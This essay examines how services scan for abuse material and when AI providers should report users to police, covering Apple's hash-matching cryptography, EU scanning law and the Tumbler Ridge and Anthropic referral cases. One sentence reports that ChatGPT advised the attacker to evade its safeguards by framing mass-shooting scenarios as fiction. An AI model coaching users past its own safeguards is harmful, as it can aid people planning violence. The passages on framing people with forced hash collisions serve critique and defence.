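Apple wanted to hide the list from users and the hashes of innocent photos from itself. Users who had the list could test which images were on it. *Private set intersection* lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. It relies on a kind of arithmetic in which raising a number to a secret power is easy but working out the power from the result is practically impossible.

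In a simplified version of the scheme, *h*(*x*) is a number computed from the hash *x* of a listed image, and *a* is a secret that only Apple's server knows.

1. Apple puts *h*(*x*)^*a* on every phone. The phone can't recover *x* from it.
2. For a photo with hash *y*, the phone looks up the list entry in the position that *y* points to. It picks a random secret *b* and sends the server *h*(*y*)^*b*, together with a *safety voucher* locked with a key made from *h*(*x*)^*ab*.
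3. The server raises *h*(*y*)^*b* to the power *a*, which gives *h*(*y*)^*ab*. If *x* and *y* are equal, this is the right key and the lock opens. Otherwise the key is useless.

The phone does the same for every photo and never learns which ones matched.

With this lock alone, a single match would expose a photo, so each voucher has a second lock inside the first. The phone encrypts a low-resolution copy of the photo with a key for the whole account, and puts one piece of that key, called a share, in each voucher. *Threshold secret sharing*, which Adi Shamir described in 1979, makes the shares useless until there are enough of them. The phone hides the key *s* in a formula whose other coefficients *c* are random:

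$$f(z) = s + c_1 z + c_2 z^2 + \dots + c_{t-1} z^{t-1}$$

Each share is one point on this curve. Any *t* points determine the curve and therefore the key *s*, but *t* − 1 points leave every possible key equally likely. If *t* is 2, the curve is a straight line and the key is the height at which it crosses the vertical axis. Two points determine the line, but a line through just one point could cross the axis at any height.

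The server could still count how many outer locks had opened on an account below the threshold. To prevent this, the phone replaces some vouchers with dummies, which the server can't tell from real matches until it has enough real ones.

According to Apple's (2021) review of the design's security, once an account's matches exceed the threshold, the server decrypts the low-resolution copies of the matching photos and learns nothing about the others. It then checks the copies with a second, independent perceptual hash. If they still match, Apple's reviewers look at them, and if the images show abuse, the reviewers disable the account and report it to NCMEC.

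The cryptography limited only what this system could reveal. In 2021 Apple also held keys that could decrypt ordinary iCloud photo libraries, so users still had to trust it not to look at their photos in other ways.

### Apple's threshold of 30

Apple compared 100 million harmless photos with NCMEC's list and got three false matches. For safety, it assumed a rate of one in a million. Apple calls this two orders of magnitude more cautious than its measurement, but the factor is about 33. It aimed to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion, and expected to start by flagging only accounts with more than 30 matching images.

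If false matches are independent and a harmless library produces λ of them on average, the chance of at least *k* is

$$P(X \ge k) = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^i}{i!}$$

At Apple's assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photos gives λ = 0.1. The last column of the table covers an owner with exactly one listed image, whose account opens only if false matches make up the rest of the required matches.

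| Matches needed | Chance that a harmless library opens | Harmless libraries opened, per billion | Chance that a library with one listed image opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 95 million | 100% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 4.7 million | 9.5% |
| 3 | 1 in 6,500 | 155,000 | 0.5% |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 77 | 1 in 260,000 |

Requiring one more match greatly increases the protection for harmless users, and almost as much for someone who has one listed image. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 meets the one-in-a-trillion target for libraries of up to about six million photos. Apple says it assumed a library larger than any that exists, so its figures are consistent.

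Open Privacy's *ftpsi parameters*, a critique from a Canadian nonprofit, objects that nobody outside Apple knows what was in the 100 million test photos, and that the error rate may differ between kinds of image. Apple tested only about 500,000 pornographic pictures. It found no false matches among them, but by the rule for zero errors given earlier, the true rate could be as high as six in a million. Even at that rate, someone would need about a million such pictures before the risk exceeded Apple's target, so the threshold works well even if the error rate was underestimated.

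The threshold protects much less well against false matches that occur in groups. A phone can take 40 nearly identical frames in a burst, and a perceptual hash is designed to treat them alike. If a library of 100,000 photos consisted of 2,500 such bursts, and a whole burst matched whenever one frame did, the chance of passing 30 matches would be about 0.25%, or 2.5 billion times the target. A system could avoid this by counting near-identical pictures as one match. Otherwise, an innocent owner would depend on the second hash and the reviewers to catch the error.

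### Why a threshold suits collections and not plans

The threshold would leave anyone with 30 or fewer listed images undetected, which is a serious drawback. If this is tolerable, it is because people who collect these images often have many, and because each match is strong evidence by itself. A listed image is illegal whatever its owner intended. A collection below the threshold may also grow past it later.

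Someone planning an attack describes it in new words, so the plan matches no list, and they may mention it only once. The attack could be over before a thirtieth piece of evidence arrived. Lowering the threshold to one would catch the single mention but remove the protection against false matches.

A provider could instead count flags from a classifier, which can recognize text it has never seen, and use the same cryptography to keep an account's conversations locked until more than 30 of them are flagged. The planner in the earlier illustration had only 20 conversations, so they would stay locked even if the classifier flagged them all. But suppose a student asked 1,000 harmless security questions in a year, and the classifier wrongly flagged 6.7% of them, the same rate as a probe in Google DeepMind's tests. The student would collect about 67 flags, and the system would unlock the student's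 conversations.

The method would work better for text that many people copy, such as a weapons manual circulating online or a popular jailbreak prompt. But unless the model runs in a secure enclave, the provider could save a copy of each prompt before encrypting it, so users would have to rely on the provider's promise not to do this as well as on the mathematics of the threshold.

### Forced matches

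Apple's plan was a form of *client-side scanning*, in which software on the user's device examines content before encryption or after decryption. The best-known critique is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), whose 14 authors include several pioneers of modern cryptography. They concluded that no version of client-side scanning would help the police substantially without putting law-abiding people at undue risk.

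Someone could exploit such a system to frame an innocent person. NeuralHash was on users' phones, where anyone could study it, and researchers soon published ways to fool it. An attacker could alter a picture of a cat until it had the same hash as a listed image, then send the victim enough such pictures to pass the threshold. The victim would also have to save them to iCloud, because Apple's system checked only photos being uploaded there.

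Apple's answer was the second hash and the human reviewers. The blog Educated Guesswork points out that the low-resolution copy has to be good enough for a person to compare with the real image, and if it is, a reviewer will see a cat. The attacker also can't test pictures against the second hash if Apple keeps that hash on its server. These checks are a convincing defence against doctored pictures, but they don't help someone who receives real abuse images. Abelson and colleagues note that people already harass journalists by sending them such images and then reporting them.

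### Longer lists

The more serious objection is that the list, like the categories of a safety label, could grow. A government that wanted to find photos of a protest would only need to get their hashes onto the list. Abelson and colleagues cite a precedent from 2009, when China required all new computers to have Green Dam, a program the authorities presented as a pornography filter. The program also searched for political keywords such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them.

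As protections, Apple said it would use only hashes supplied independently by at least two child-safety organizations under different governments, and would give every user worldwide the same list. If other pictures got onto the list anyway, it said, its reviewers would see that they didn't show abuse and would report nobody. Apple also promised to refuse any request to add other material.

Abelson and colleagues describe an attack that could get around the first protection. Someone alters a real abuse image until it has the same hash as a photo of the Tiananmen protests, then lets the altered image circulate. Child-safety organizations in two countries could both list that image in good faith, and the system would then match the protest photo too. The reviewers would still stop a report, provided Apple kept to its policy. But a law could force Apple to change that policy, and Abelson and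 colleagues say the EU, the UK and Australia can already legally order companies to repurpose scanning tools.

Scanning text would cause more trouble than scanning pictures. At the time, Europol, the EU's police agency, searched text with a list of some 5,000 words about drugs and guns. Abelson and colleagues expected that using such a list on everyone's phone would flag many hunters, gun collectors and writers, even with a threshold for the number of matching words.

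Apple postponed the launch. It abandoned the plan in December 2022, according to the dated list of earlier posts in Tsai's *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (2025). In 2023 it explained that scanning everyone's stored photos would give thieves new openings and could lead to wider surveillance, which were largely the arguments it had rejected two years earlier.

### Lists that the public can check

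Nobody may publish the images on the list, so outsiders can't inspect it. Apple planned to publish a *root hash*, a short fingerprint of the entire encrypted list, with each version of its software. Users could compare this with the fingerprint of the list on their own phones to confirm that they had the same list as everybody else. An auditor could also confirm, without seeing any image, that the list contained only hashes that both organizations had supplied.

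These checks would expose a secret list made for one dissident, or an entry that Apple had added by itself, but they wouldn't show what the listed images depict. In 2023 Sarah Scheffler, Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer published three protocols that go further. Outside groups can certify that they approved the list, the provider can prove that a lawful picture is not on it, and users eventually learn if the system wrongly matched one of their pictures. A newspaper could demand proof that its photo of a protest wasn't on the list, but it would have to know which photo to ask about. A provider can also comply with all three protocols and still stop using them if a government insists.

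A chatbot's safety classifier is harder to check in this way because it has no list of entries. A provider could prove that the classifier doesn't flag one sentence about a protest, but the proof wouldn't cover other ways of phrasing it.

### User reports and metadata

Providers can find some abuse without scanning messages. In an encrypted messaging app, the recipient of a threat can send a copy to the provider, which learns only what the recipient chooses to show. The provider can also use metadata to notice, for instance, an adult's account that contacts hundreds of children it has no connection with.

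In 2022 Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, published a survey of providers that together served billions of users. More of them used reporting tools than used automated scanning or metadata. They strongly agreed that automated scanning was the most useful way to find images of child abuse, but considered it much less useful for other kinds of abuse. These are opinions rather than measured detection rates, but they suggest that the success of scanning for known images is a poor guide to how well scanning would work for other kinds of abuse.

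User reports work because a message has a recipient. A chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, and someone getting help with a poisoning won't report it. The intended victim doesn't know the conversation exists. Sometimes another person does see it, such as a partner who shares the account or a friend the user shows an answer to. Providers should make it easy for these people to report what they saw, even if they have no account. Such reports would be rare, but they would probably be right far more often than flags from a classifier that checks everyone.

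Metadata doesn't fill the gap, because a lone planner's use of a chatbot can look like anyone else's.

### European rules on scanning messages

European lawmakers have argued since 2022 about whether companies should scan everyone's messages for child abuse or only those of people under suspicion. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of messages, so a messaging service needs a legal exception to scan them. A temporary exception from 2021 expired on April 3, 2026. A week earlier, members of the European Parliament had voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). Parliament had proposed to keep the exception but to allow searches for new abuse images or for *grooming*, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes, only after a concrete report, such as one from a user.

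The exception returned in July and lasts until April 3, 2028. The EU's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) allows scanning but doesn't require it. Companies may look for known images, new images and grooming, but may not scan audio. A person must confirm a suspected new image or case of grooming before the company reports it, and companies must publish how many false alarms they have. Software that scans text may detect patterns that suggest abuse, but must not be able to work out what the conversation is about. A language model that summarizes conversations would have trouble meeting that condition.

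The regulation excludes any message to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message on the phone just before encryption. The regulation covers services that carry messages between people, so a conversation with a chatbot probably falls outside it, and general data-protection law applies instead.

Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) summarizes a leaked German diplomatic cable from November 18. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, only among specific users, and only with prior approval. A strong argument for the wider search is that a list of known images can't find new victims. According to CADE's *EU extends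 interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse*, the European Commission says that reports of newly created abuse material have grown more than 200-fold in three years, partly because of AI. But searching for new images and grooming requires classifiers instead of hashes, and classifiers raise many false alarms.

By late November the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out, but a document leaked on December 1 reopened the question. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which chairs the talks among governments, proposed removing the explicit protection of encrypted messages in the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow client-side scanning. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control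 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had also urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning.

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan messages voluntarily. The governments' ambassadors discussed the proposal on December 2, and the negotiators are due to finish on December 8. If they fail, the temporary rules, which protect encrypted messages, stay in force until April 2028.

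## Deciding when to tell the police

A reviewer who reads a conversation and believes that the user may hurt someone can ban the account. A ban stops the provider's product from helping, but the person can still carry out the attack. To do more, the provider has to make a *referral*, a voluntary report of the user to the police or another authority. Each provider sets its own threshold for a referral, and the best-known case so far depended on where OpenAI had set its threshold.

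### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's response in a letter to Canada's AI minister. Human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

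About a dozen employees had debated the case, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized by The Standard. Some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged company leaders to alert the authorities, but the leaders decided against it. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was among those who overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026).

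On February 10, 2026, the banned user killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. When the attacker's name became public, the company discovered that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed. That spring, Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

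Detection and human review both worked for the original account. Software picked out one dangerous person among hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI still had the text, and some of the people who discussed it recognized the danger. More scanning or longer retention would not have changed the decision in June, which depended on the referral threshold. OpenAI failed to link the second account to the first, and better linking might have given the company another chance to decide.

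### Whether a lower threshold would have helped

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account under its revised criteria. A referral in June 2025 would have given the police more than seven months to act, but it is hard to say what they would have done. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* reports that the authorities had already dealt with the attacker several times and had apprehended her under the Mental Health Act more than once. Given that history, officers might have treated the report as routine, or they might have taken talk of gun violence more seriously. They could have done more than talk to her, since Canadian police can ask a court for a warrant to seize weapons from a person who poses a danger.

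The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that on December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the attacker's chat logs on December 8, except for conversations about making weapons and explosives. Mother Jones has already reported that ChatGPT advised the attacker to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction. The logs will supply some of the missing facts, but readers will need to check which account each message came from. If she wrote some of the worst messages after June 2025, the reviewers could not have seen them when they made their decision.

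The logs also can't show how many other accounts looked equally alarming that month. The decision not to call the police looks careless if reviewers saw five such accounts, but more like an unlucky guess if they saw 5,000 and the other 4,999 people hurt nobody. OpenAI's public statements on the case don't include the number of such accounts.

The ban may have made the attacker harder to watch, because a provider loses sight of a banned user until it recognizes a new account. OpenAI required a much higher level of concern to refer someone to the police than to ban them. It therefore banned users who fell between the two thresholds without telling anyone, and then could no longer see what they wrote.

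It is also unclear when OpenAI revised its criteria. O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months" before the letter. Global News asked for the exact date and got no answer, as it reported in *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today*. If the new rule was in force before February 10, OpenAI could have applied it to recently banned accounts, including the shooter's, which OpenAI says would have qualified. A provider that lowers its threshold should review its recent bans, since they will include people it would refer to police under the new rule. It would have to keep text from banned accounts for longer, but not text from other accounts.

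### OpenAI's revised criteria

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) still requires an "imminent and credible" risk but relaxes the evidence needed to establish one. A risk can now qualify even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Cases that suggest serious harm get a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.

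This change is sensible because few people type out a complete plan, but it makes the rule vaguer. Two reviewers can usually agree on whether a message names a date, but they may disagree about whether an angry and frightened teenager is an imminent risk. OpenAI has not published the structured criteria in that post, so outsiders can't test how consistently reviewers apply them.

On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Based on the 800 million weekly users it had a year earlier, that is about one referral for every four million users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria raised the number. OpenAI also didn't break the figure down by country or say how many referrals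 led to an arrest.

The number is small compared with OpenAI's reports of child abuse material but large compared with the emergency requests it receives from governments. The counts for January to June come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page.

| Type of disclosure | Who starts it | Number | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of child sexual exploitation | OpenAI | 126,597 | January to June |
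| Government requests for content | Authorities | 146 | January to June |
| Emergency requests | Authorities | 28 | January to June |
| Referrals to law enforcement | OpenAI | Over 200 | July to September |

OpenAI linked to two news stories to show that referrals disrupt violent plots. One was about a farmer in Brazil whom police accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

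The case may have saved a child, but no verdict has settled that. If the man was in custody continuously, the case can't be one of the 200, because counting back 54 days puts his arrest around June 20, before the third quarter began. His lawyer's complaint deserves an answer whatever he intended. The meaning of a violent statement can depend on whether the user or the model brought up the subject, so a referral should include both sides of the conversation.

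OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027 on the second half of 2026, and then one every six months, but it has committed only to including "relevant data". A useful report would give the number of accounts that reviewers considered for referral, how many they referred, and what the police found. It would also give the number of people whom reviewers decided not to refer but who later appeared in a police investigation.

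The October announcement also added milder responses than calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Since July, parents who have linked their accounts have received an alert if OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence. No such alert existed in June 2025. If it had, it might have applied to the Tumbler Ridge attacker, provided a parent had linked the accounts, because she had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor, as Corley noted in the December ruling. A mistaken alert to a parent usually does less damage than a mistaken call to the police, so a company can send one on weaker evidence. The exception is when the conversation may be about a violent parent.

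### Pressure from Canada

Federal ministers met OpenAI representatives two weeks after the attack. Justice Minister Sean Fraser warned that the government would make changes if they didn't come "very quickly" (Carrier Management, 2026). A 2024 bill on online hate had stalled because critics thought it too broad, and ministers said they would try again in 2026 with narrower measures. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

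CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic in Ottawa, argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that Canada needed enforceable duties. It also described reported talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. Outside experts would have no commercial reason to stay quiet or to over-report, but they would also read the conversations of people OpenAI would have cleared on its own. Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, raised a more basic objection in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. She asked how far the law should compel private companies "to work on behalf of the state".

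The courts may set a rule before Parliament does. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that seven families of victims had already sued OpenAI in California when 30 witnesses, including students and teachers, filed suits in September. British Columbia followed on September 21, seeking damages and a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that OpenAI has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the families' and victims' suits.

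According to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), OpenAI has asked the provincial Supreme Court to review an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce internal documents. OpenAI may have good legal grounds, but without those documents the public has to judge the June decision from leaks and a three-page letter from the company.

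A win for the plaintiffs could lead AI companies everywhere to lower their thresholds for reporting users to the police. If a company has to pay for failing to report an attacker but not for reporting an innocent person, its lawyers will advise it to report whenever there is doubt.

### Two referrals from Anthropic

Anthropic reported two users to police within about six weeks in 2026, but it has publicly confirmed only one of the cases. The main accounts, Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), draw partly on police records.

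| | San Francisco, August | Bonita Springs, Florida, September |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged messages | The user had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as the target | The user would "shoot up" the sheriff's office, and later had a new gun |
| What the police record describes | Anthropic told officers that the man meant to kill its employees | Automated systems flagged the messages, a human team read them, and Anthropic told the police |
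| Anthropic's public position | A spokesperson confirmed that the safeguards had worked "as intended" | No public confirmation of how it handled the case |
| The user's explanation | He was joking | She used Claude as a diary |
| Outcome | No arrest or charge by September 4 | Arrest and a felony charge |

Only the Florida referral is known to have led to an arrest, and the account of Anthropic's part in it comes from the arrest report. The sequence of events in that report is believable because it matches Anthropic's general description of its safeguards.

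In the San Francisco case, the man wrote his messages on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic notified the police at nine the following Tuesday morning. Almost four days is a long time if the danger is imminent. The public record doesn't show when a reviewer first saw the messages, so the delay could have come from the software, weekend staffing or a long internal debate. The threat was also against Anthropic's own staff, and the company could hardly have ignored it, so the case is weak evidence of how it would treat a similar threat against a stranger.

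Florida law makes it a felony to send or post a written threat of a mass shooting in a way that lets another person see it. A lawyer for the woman charged in Florida could argue that she was writing to a machine. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's reviewers are people and that its policies warn users about them. If a court accepted that reply, the safety review would have helped to make a private outburst a crime.

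Both users allegedly made explicit threats and mentioned guns, so almost any threshold for telling the police would have covered them. Brinsa objects that Anthropic doesn't publish its threshold or explain what happens to conversations that fall below it, but doesn't argue that Anthropic should not have told the police. Tech Times UK quotes the closest thing to a public rule, an exception in Anthropic's policies for emergencies involving imminent death or physical harm.

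### What violent words predict

Most people have violent thoughts at some point. In surveys that the psychologists Douglas Kenrick and Virgil Sheets published in 1993, a majority of both male and female American university students said they had fantasized at least once about killing someone. Almost certainly, very few of those students went on to kill anyone.

A spoken threat is stronger evidence than a fantasy, but still weak. In 2004 Dewey Cornell and colleagues reported on 188 threats that students had made in 35 Virginia schools. The schools' assessment teams quickly resolved 70% of them as jokes or flashes of anger, and principals later knew of no violent threat that a student had carried out. These results suggest that schools can handle most threats without the police, though they don't prove that all the students were harmless, because the teams had intervened in the serious cases.

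Threats that reach a criminal court are different. Lisa Warren and colleagues followed 613 people in Victoria, Australia, who had been convicted of threatening to kill. Within ten years, 44% had been convicted of a later violent offence, and 19 people, or 3%, had committed homicide. That homicide rate is far higher than the general population's, but 97% of the group did not kill anyone in that time.

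Research on attackers describes how many of them talk about their plans beforehand, but a reviewer needs to know how many of the people who talk this way will attack. In 2002 the US Secret Service and Department of Education published a study of 37 school attacks. In 81% of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was thinking about or planning it, though only 17% of the attackers had threatened their target directly. People sometimes cite findings like these to argue that companies should report every violent message. When attacks are this rare, however, the share of attackers who talk beforehand can be thousands of times higher than the share of talkers who attack, for the same reason that most flags in the earlier screening calculation were false.

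### A choice between two errors

If the company raises its threshold for telling the police, it will report fewer harmless people but also fail to report more attackers. In the invented example below, reviewers are worried about 10,000 accounts, and ten of the owners will attack someone.

| The provider refers users who | Attackers referred | Harmless people referred |
|---|---|---|
| Give a target, a weapon and a date | 2 | 20 |
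| Show signs of imminent risk without a full plan | 6 | 500 |
| Say in any way that they want to hurt someone | 10 | 9,990 |

Moving from the strictest rule to the middle one finds four more attackers and refers 480 more harmless people, or 120 for each additional attacker. Moving from the middle rule to the loosest also finds four more attackers, but refers about 2,400 more harmless people for each one.

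Whether that price is worth paying depends on the harm that a referral prevents. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack, *r* the chance that a referral would stop the attack, *V* the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of referring an innocent person. A referral does more good than harm on average when

$$p\,r\,V > (1-p)\,C, \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{rV}$$

Suppose an attack is 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, and referring someone who would otherwise carry out an attack stops it one time in ten. A referral is then worthwhile if the odds that the person would attack are at least 1 to 1,000. The middle rule meets that threshold, but the loosest one doesn't. This is a good argument against the standard OpenAI used in 2025, because a company shouldn't wait until an attack is likely when lives are at stake.

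However, the chance *r* depends on how many reports the police receive. A force that receives 20 reports can visit everyone, while one that receives 10,000 may only skim them. If *r* falls from one in ten to one in a hundred, the break-even odds become 1 to 100, and even the middle rule no longer breaks even. Stanford researchers concluded in 2024, for example, that the American system for reporting child abuse material was sending police more reports than they could investigate, and that police often couldn't tell which ones were urgent.

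The formula also treats each referral separately, so it leaves out people who were never referred but stop confiding in an assistant because they have heard that they could be. OpenAI made a version of this argument in February when, according to The Standard, it defended its high threshold by warning that broader alerts could cause unintended harm. The argument is sound, but the company applied it to a case in which some of its staff saw a real danger.

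### What a wrongful referral does

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the images as child abuse, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police obtained his searches, location history, messages and photos. The investigator concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account, as the New York Times reported in 2022. He lost his email, phone number and years of family pictures.

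Few countries count such mistakes, but Ireland has some figures. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that in 2020 the national police received 4,192 reports from NCMEC, the American clearing house for company reports. The police confirmed abuse material in 852, about 20%, and classed 471 as false positives. Many of the others fell outside the legal definition or gave the police too little to act on. These reports concerned images that an officer could judge directly. To assess a referral for violence, an officer has to judge what someone will do next, which is harder.

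A visit from armed officers is also dangerous, particularly for someone in a mental health crisis. The Washington Post has recorded fatal US police shootings since 2015, and roughly a fifth of the people killed were known to have a mental illness. An innocent person can also lose a job, custody of a child or the right to stay in a country because of a referral, even if they are never charged.

People seeking help are especially at risk of being reported, because asking for help often means describing their worst thoughts. In 2008, Nichole Fairbrother and Sheila Woody found that close to half of the new mothers they studied had had unwanted thoughts of deliberately harming their baby. Such thoughts are usually a sign of anxiety, not intent. A mother who describes them to a chatbot needs to hear that they are common, but she may tell nobody if she believes the police will read her message.

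OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning (ABC7 Bay Area, *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, 2025). Under OpenAI's rule, as Gizmodo described it in 2025, the model steers users who want to hurt themselves towards help, while conversations about hurting others go to human reviewers. This distinction is humane, but a suicidal person can also be furious with someone else, and then both parts of the rule apply to the same conversation.

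Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many users were angry when OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might call the police. Their anger doesn't show that they changed what they wrote. A provider could measure part of any effect on what users write by using only totals to check whether conversations about violent thoughts became rarer after publicity about an arrest.

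### What the law permits and requires

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that carry or store messages for the public from disclosing the contents of those messages. An exception allows a company to disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception doesn't require the company to do so.

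The act may not cover chatbots. OpenAI relied on it in trying to keep the Tumbler Ridge logs sealed, but Corley ruled that the company hadn't shown that it applies to ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press. The ruling was about sealing documents, and other courts may disagree. If the act doesn't apply, its general ban on disclosure doesn't protect ChatGPT users, and they have to rely more on the company's privacy policy and other laws.

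Canada's federal privacy law also lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. A separate provision allows disclosure to the authorities when the company has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is about to break the law. So the law probably allowed OpenAI to make a referral in June 2025, and its own policy was the obstacle.

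US law does require a provider that learns of apparent child abuse material to report it to NCMEC, which passes reports on to the police. The law doesn't require the provider to search for it. OpenAI notes that several reports can concern the same user or the same image, so the table's 126,597 reports do not represent that many offenders. A legal duty works fairly well here because the image is itself evidence of a crime, so the company doesn't have to predict anything.

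The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further. It requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly if it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, even if the crime hasn't happened yet but is likely to. It is still debatable whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosting.

### The therapist's duty to warn

Supporters of a legal duty for AI companies often compare them to therapists. In 1969 a patient at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist whose patient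 poses a serious danger must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

The comparison with therapists has some force, because people confide in chatbots as they would in a therapist, and the provider may be the only one who knows about a threat. But a therapist has met the patient, can ask further questions, and is trained to judge the answers, while an OpenAI reviewer has only a transcript from a stranger, who may be writing fiction. American law normally imposes no duty to control another person's conduct unless there is a special relationship, and a subscription probably does not create one.

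Even a therapist's duty might not have covered Tumbler Ridge. California later narrowed that duty by statute to serious threats of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and OpenAI has said it found no credible and imminent plan. Telling the police also may not be enough. In the original case, the psychologist reported the man to the police, who released him.

There is some evidence that the duty backfires. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated in 2014 that laws requiring therapists to warn had raised homicides by 5%, perhaps because patients stopped talking about violence or therapists stopped treating violent patients. The estimate is surprisingly large given how few killers see a therapist beforehand, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Still, it is plausible that the laws raised homicides, and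 a company with hundreds of millions of users could discourage far more people from talking.

An AI company could also respond to a legal duty to report threats in ways that a therapist can't. If the duty covered only what its staff actually knew, the company could reduce its liability by having them read less, as its sealed systems for business customers already allow. If the duty covered what the company should have known, the company would be safest scanning everything and referring every doubtful case. Lawmakers could instead copy the rule for child abuse images and require companies to report what their reviewers find, but not to search. They would still have to define a reportable threat, and a definition as strict as OpenAI's in June 2025 would have left that account unreported.

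## Who should be able to identify a user

A referral helps the police only if it leads them to a person, so somebody has to *identify* the user, which means linking the conversation to an account or name. On an ordinary service, the provider can always do this because it runs the account database, but it could limit how many of its staff can. Reviewers could work with case numbers while a separate service held the table connecting those numbers to accounts and released a name only after the right people approved.

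### Five possible decision-makers

| Who decides | What they see | How fast they can act | Whom they answer to | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider's safety staff | The conversation and the account's history | Minutes to days | The company's managers | Snooping, bribes and commercial pressure |
| The business customer | The full alert, and who the employee is | Hours, if someone is watching | Its own managers and regulators | The customer is the offender, or punishes a whistleblower |
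| A court | What the police put in a sworn application | Hours to weeks | Higher courts | The judge hears only one side |
| An independent body | The file the provider sends | Hours to days | A parliament or regulator | Too few staff, or too close to the police |
| Several parties together | The same file, or a part each | As long as the last necessary approval takes | A different authority for each | Delay, or pressure on all of them at once |

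The provider's staff can usually identify a user fastest, since they already have the text. They also face the fewest outside checks. Gray (2024) explains in *Is Google a State Agent?* that the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches, restrains governments, not private companies. If a reviewer reads someone's chats out of curiosity, the user has to rely on the company's rules and privacy statutes.

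A judge has no stake in the company's reputation and can refuse a request to identify a user. But courts don't look for cases themselves. The police have to apply, and they can't do that for a conversation they have never heard of. A court can therefore check an identification, but someone else has to notice the danger first.

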